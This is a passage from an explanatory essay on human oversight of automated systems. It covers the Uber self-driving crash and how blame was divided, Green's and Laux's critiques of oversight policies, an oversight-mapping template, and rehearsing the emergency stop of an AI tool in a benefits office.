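Prosecutors in a neighbouring county, who had taken over the decision on Uber's liability, announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Nobody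 else faced criminal charges, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

### Does the crumple zone fit?

Vasquez took nearly all of the criminal blame, but she had more control over the outcome than the term "moral crumple zone" implies. She could steer and brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. The question raised in the law journal is whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but by the NTSB's estimate Vasquez would not have needed to.

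Her training and experience also weaken the excuse. Uber had trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she knew the rule about phones. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power and could have gained the knowledge she needed by looking up.

The operator's self-control is harder to judge. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and adds that people monitor reliable machines poorly. This does not excuse her streaming a show, which she chose to do before the car left the garage. But it means Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching, and it had already caught 18 doing so. Under Thompson's test, Uber's managers therefore cannot plead ignorance.

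The crumple zone therefore explains how blame was divided better than it explains Vasquez's own conduct. She deserved some of the blame, but the division was distorted because prosecutors charged only her, and not the people who removed the second operator, switched off the Volvo's braking and left the recordings unwatched. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons, since a crime is harder to prove when many people contribute to a decision. For the same reason, an organisation can't rely on the criminal law to identify the people who weakened its oversight.

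Uber changed several of those decisions after the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes herself, whereas Uber could have made most of them before Herzberg died, although it needed Volvo's help with the braking.

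### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight may do harm if people often fail at it. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that the policymakers had in every case assumed, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

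He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that promising human review legitimises flawed tools without fixing them, because it makes them seem safe enough to adopt. The promise also lets the supplier and the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In the benefits office, a councillor who worries about wrong refusals might vote for the tool because four people will check its work. She might vote against it if she knew that they would catch 12 out of 60 errors.

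Green proposes to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. The burden of proof would rest on the agency, rather than on a claimant who has to show that oversight failed after she has lost her rent money.

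Gathering this evidence would take a small office a lot of staff time. Suppose the city wants to show that its reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors in full reviews. It plants 50 known errors, and the reviewers catch 40. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. To make errors as rare in the test as in real work, the city would have to spread the 50 among 1,000 claims, which would occupy all four reviewers for five and a half days. The office could use fewer claims if it made errors more common, but reviewers who find an error in every third claim will pay more attention than they normally would.

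An agency cannot fully test oversight of a tool it is not yet using. It can run the tool on past claims, or alongside caseworkers who decide without it, but neither test will show how attentive reviewers will be after a year of using it. The approval Green proposes would therefore need a review date and a condition for withdrawal.

Delaying a tool can also harm people. If caseworkers without the tool wrongly refuse 8 per cent of claims and the tool with its weak reviewers wrongly refuses 4 per cent, more people are wrongly refused money during every month spent on approval. Green's proposal lets an agency offer that comparison as its justification, but the agency would then have to measure its own error rate, which few offices do.

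Public review might also become a formality, because US federal agencies use AI in thousands of ways and no legislature could examine each of them closely. Requiring evidence seems most valuable for tools that can take away someone's income, liberty or medical care. A short record would be enough for a program that sorts incoming post.

The hotline study is a reason not to fully accept Green's pessimism about human ability, because it shows that people can catch a machine's errors under some conditions. His proposal still stands, since an agency whose staff work under such conditions should be able to show it.

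### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, shares these doubts but focuses on the overseers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he observes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He finds that the AI Act addresses their competence but offers little guidance on making oversight effective.

Democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove a minister, courts can overturn her decisions, and she must give reasons in public. Citizens can then trust the institution without trusting the person. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's competence, accountability that people can enforce, and transparency.

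A reviewer in the benefits office would briefly record her reasons for approvals as well as overrides. Her assignment would end after a fixed term unless someone renewed it, and a colleague would decide the hardest claims with her. The team manager who sets the daily target would have no say in judging her reviews. A claimant could challenge her reviews before an independent body, and the office would publish the results.

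Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. A caseworker who must approve a refusal before it takes effect does the first kind, and a specialist who rechecks a sample the following week does the second. The caseworker mainly needs time and independence from the tool's suggestion, while the specialist needs access to many past cases and the power to reopen them. Giving both the same training and the same screen will therefore probably serve neither well.

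If two of the four reviewers independently check each claim and each catches 80 per cent of errors, together they will catch 96 per cent. But the team then completes only 90 full reviews a day instead of 180. A random 90 claims contain 4.5 errors on average, of which the pairs find about 4.3. Working alone, the reviewers would find 7.2 errors across 180 claims. Pairing makes sense for the few claims where a mistake would be very serious, but not for the whole queue.

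Even the 96 per cent figure holds only if the second reviewer does not relax because of the first. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a hiring example, where each of two designated overseers might leave the checking to the other. Uber's two-person crews had separate tasks, which made it clearer who was supposed to watch the road.

Fixed terms have a drawback too, because a reviewer who leaves after a year takes her knowledge of how the tool behaves with her. Constant checking can also make good staff feel distrusted, and they may then choose whichever answer is easiest to defend. Laux's principles are most convincing where they constrain those with power over the reviewers, such as the manager with the target. If applied only to reviewers, they would add to the burdens of the people who already have the least control.

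### A template for finding the gaps

An office that wants to apply these ideas first has to know what oversight it has. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for describing it, which came out of a research seminar in Germany in 2025. The office starts by describing the work itself: the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, whether it concerns single outputs, the system as a whole or legal compliance, the office then describes the overseer's task, technology, personnel and organisation. Finally, it sets out how people in each layer monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

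With three layers, this comes to 28 entries. In the benefits office, most of the entries for single outputs would be easy to complete. The director would have trouble with the entry for the people who watch for repeated errors, because nobody there does. Another entry records whether overseers have the authority to halt the system, which the caseworkers do not.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it exposed dependencies and risks that people might otherwise have missed, such as the diffusion of responsibility between the two overseers in hiring. But they were testing their own method and don't report a comparison with organisations that used another template or none, so it is still unknown whether the template reduces harm.

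Good answers require people who know the work, the technology and the rules, and a small office may have only people who know the work. The effort also grows with the number of uses. An agency with 90 high-impact uses, as Veterans Affairs has, could have 2,520 entries to write and keep current. Filling in the template can also become a compliance routine. The director could make the document look complete by writing "adequate" under resources and "caseworkers escalate concerns" under intervention.

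The office can make evasion harder by requiring numbers. If the entry on resources has to state the recommendations per day, the reviewers' hours and the minutes a full review takes, readers can calculate that reviewers have 72 seconds for an eight-minute task. The entry on intervention could give the date somebody last stopped the tool and how long stopping it took.

### Rehearsing a stop

The office needs to rehearse to have such a date. In a simple rehearsal, the IT manager inserts a batch of test claims with an obvious fault, such as incomes entered as zero, and tells only the director. The office then records when a caseworker notices, whom she contacts, how long she waits for permission and when the recommendations stop. It also records what happens to claims already in the queue and whether staff can keep deciding new ones by hand.

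If a faulty update makes a fifth of the tool's 200 hourly recommendations wrong, the office receives 40 wrong recommendations an hour. A caseworker who can pause the tool within 15 minutes of noticing the fault limits further wrong recommendations to ten. If she has to wait a full working day for the director's approval, the office receives 240 more. A rehearsal may also show that the stop button works only for administrators, or that it hides recommendations from the screen while the supplier's server keeps issuing letters.

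Published accounts of such tests for office AI are hard to find. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, makes the nearest proposal. It argues that rules should require reviewers to show that they can override a system, not just to be present. It also calls for regular practice without the AI, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot, because people lose skills they no longer use.

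There is some evidence that using AI can make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have contributed. If the effect is real, a hospital that stops a faulty system may be handing the work back to people who do it less well than they used to.

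Rehearsals and practice both reduce output. A two-hour pause holds up 400 recommendations, and four caseworkers can decide at most 60 claims in that time. An exercise should not make claimants' rent late, so the office would have to schedule it for a quiet day or bring in extra staff. A live test is too dangerous on some systems. A hospital should not switch off its sepsis alerts for a test, but it can rehearse on a copy of the system or have the night staff talk through each step with the telephone numbers they would use in an emergency. If the supplier runs the system, the contract has to require the supplier to take part.

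Staff may also behave differently in a rehearsal than in daily work. They do not risk their careers by stopping the tool during an exercise the director ordered. A caseworker with a backlog and an impatient manager may hesitate to stop it, especially if the last person who did so turned out to be wrong. The office can test for this hesitation only indirectly, for instance by checking how it treated people who raised false alarms.

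A successful exercise also does not guarantee attention months later. Vasquez had passed her training on a closed course, where she knew that something was about to cross the road. Uber needed to know whether its operators were still watching the road after their seventieth uneventful lap, and it could have checked using the cameras already in its cars.
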